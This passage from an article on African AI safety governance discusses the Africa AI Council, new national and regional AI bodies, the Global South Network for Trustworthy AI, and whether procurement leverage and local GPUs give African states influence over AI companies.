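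African institutions have moved more slowly on safety. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, approved an Africa AI Council in April 2025. Njoya (2025), in *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council*, lists the Council's focus areas as computing infrastructure, data governance, skills and industrial applications. The list closely resembles Tsado's own priorities and does not include safety. A month later, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, urged the Council to convene a temporary safety working group, followed by a permanent task force.

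Smart Africa's board established the Council that November, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a sponsored press release. It has seven government ministers and eight independent members. One of the eight is Microsoft's head of government affairs for Africa, according to Tech and Biz's *Microsoft’s Akua Gyekye Elected to Inaugural Africa AI Council*. That is an odd choice for a body that may have to negotiate with Microsoft. The Council had met in person by March 2026. In July Orembo was still calling for a regional safety institute under the AU, arguing that 54 separate ones would be unrealistic.

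New African AI bodies keep appearing. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* (Njaaga) describes an Africa Public Interest AI Council that will advise governments on public participation, data ownership and risks to democracy. Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective on 1 December (Africapreneurs, 2026, *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective*). It is too early to say whether the newest of these will matter.

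The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a research network launched at a summit in India in February 2026, has a more specific programme. Its partners in Asia, Africa and Latin America plan to build multilingual tests, classify gender-related harms, write guidelines for government purchasing, improve evaluation methods and assess AI tools for health workers. Frontier AI companies had just promised at the summit to share usage data and test their models in more languages. But these promises are voluntary, and Amir Banifatemi of the IT company Cognizant said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

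Thigo wants governments to write safety benchmarks and audits into their purchasing contracts, when companies most want their business. He said that big AI companies respond more readily to market pressure than to regulation, and that Kenyans are the biggest users of ChatGPT. This complicates Tsado's contrast between builders and consumers, because a large group of consumers also has some power if its government knows how to negotiate.

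Cases where hardware has brought influence are harder to find. Cassava chose South Africa for its first GPUs, but Kenya, not South Africa, belongs to the safety institutes' network. When asked how African countries could cooperate better, Thigo said "Stop competing" and complained about the race to build the best data centres.

Chips may matter more in the long run. Costa Rica's science minister said in Geneva that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about AI's risks. This is probably the best safety argument for Tsado's hardware, although he has not made it. African researchers with their own GPUs could publish test results that companies and other governments would have to answer. They would also need salaries, and much of that money now comes from abroad. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British government funded both the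 paper by Segun and colleagues and Shock's work with Ireri.
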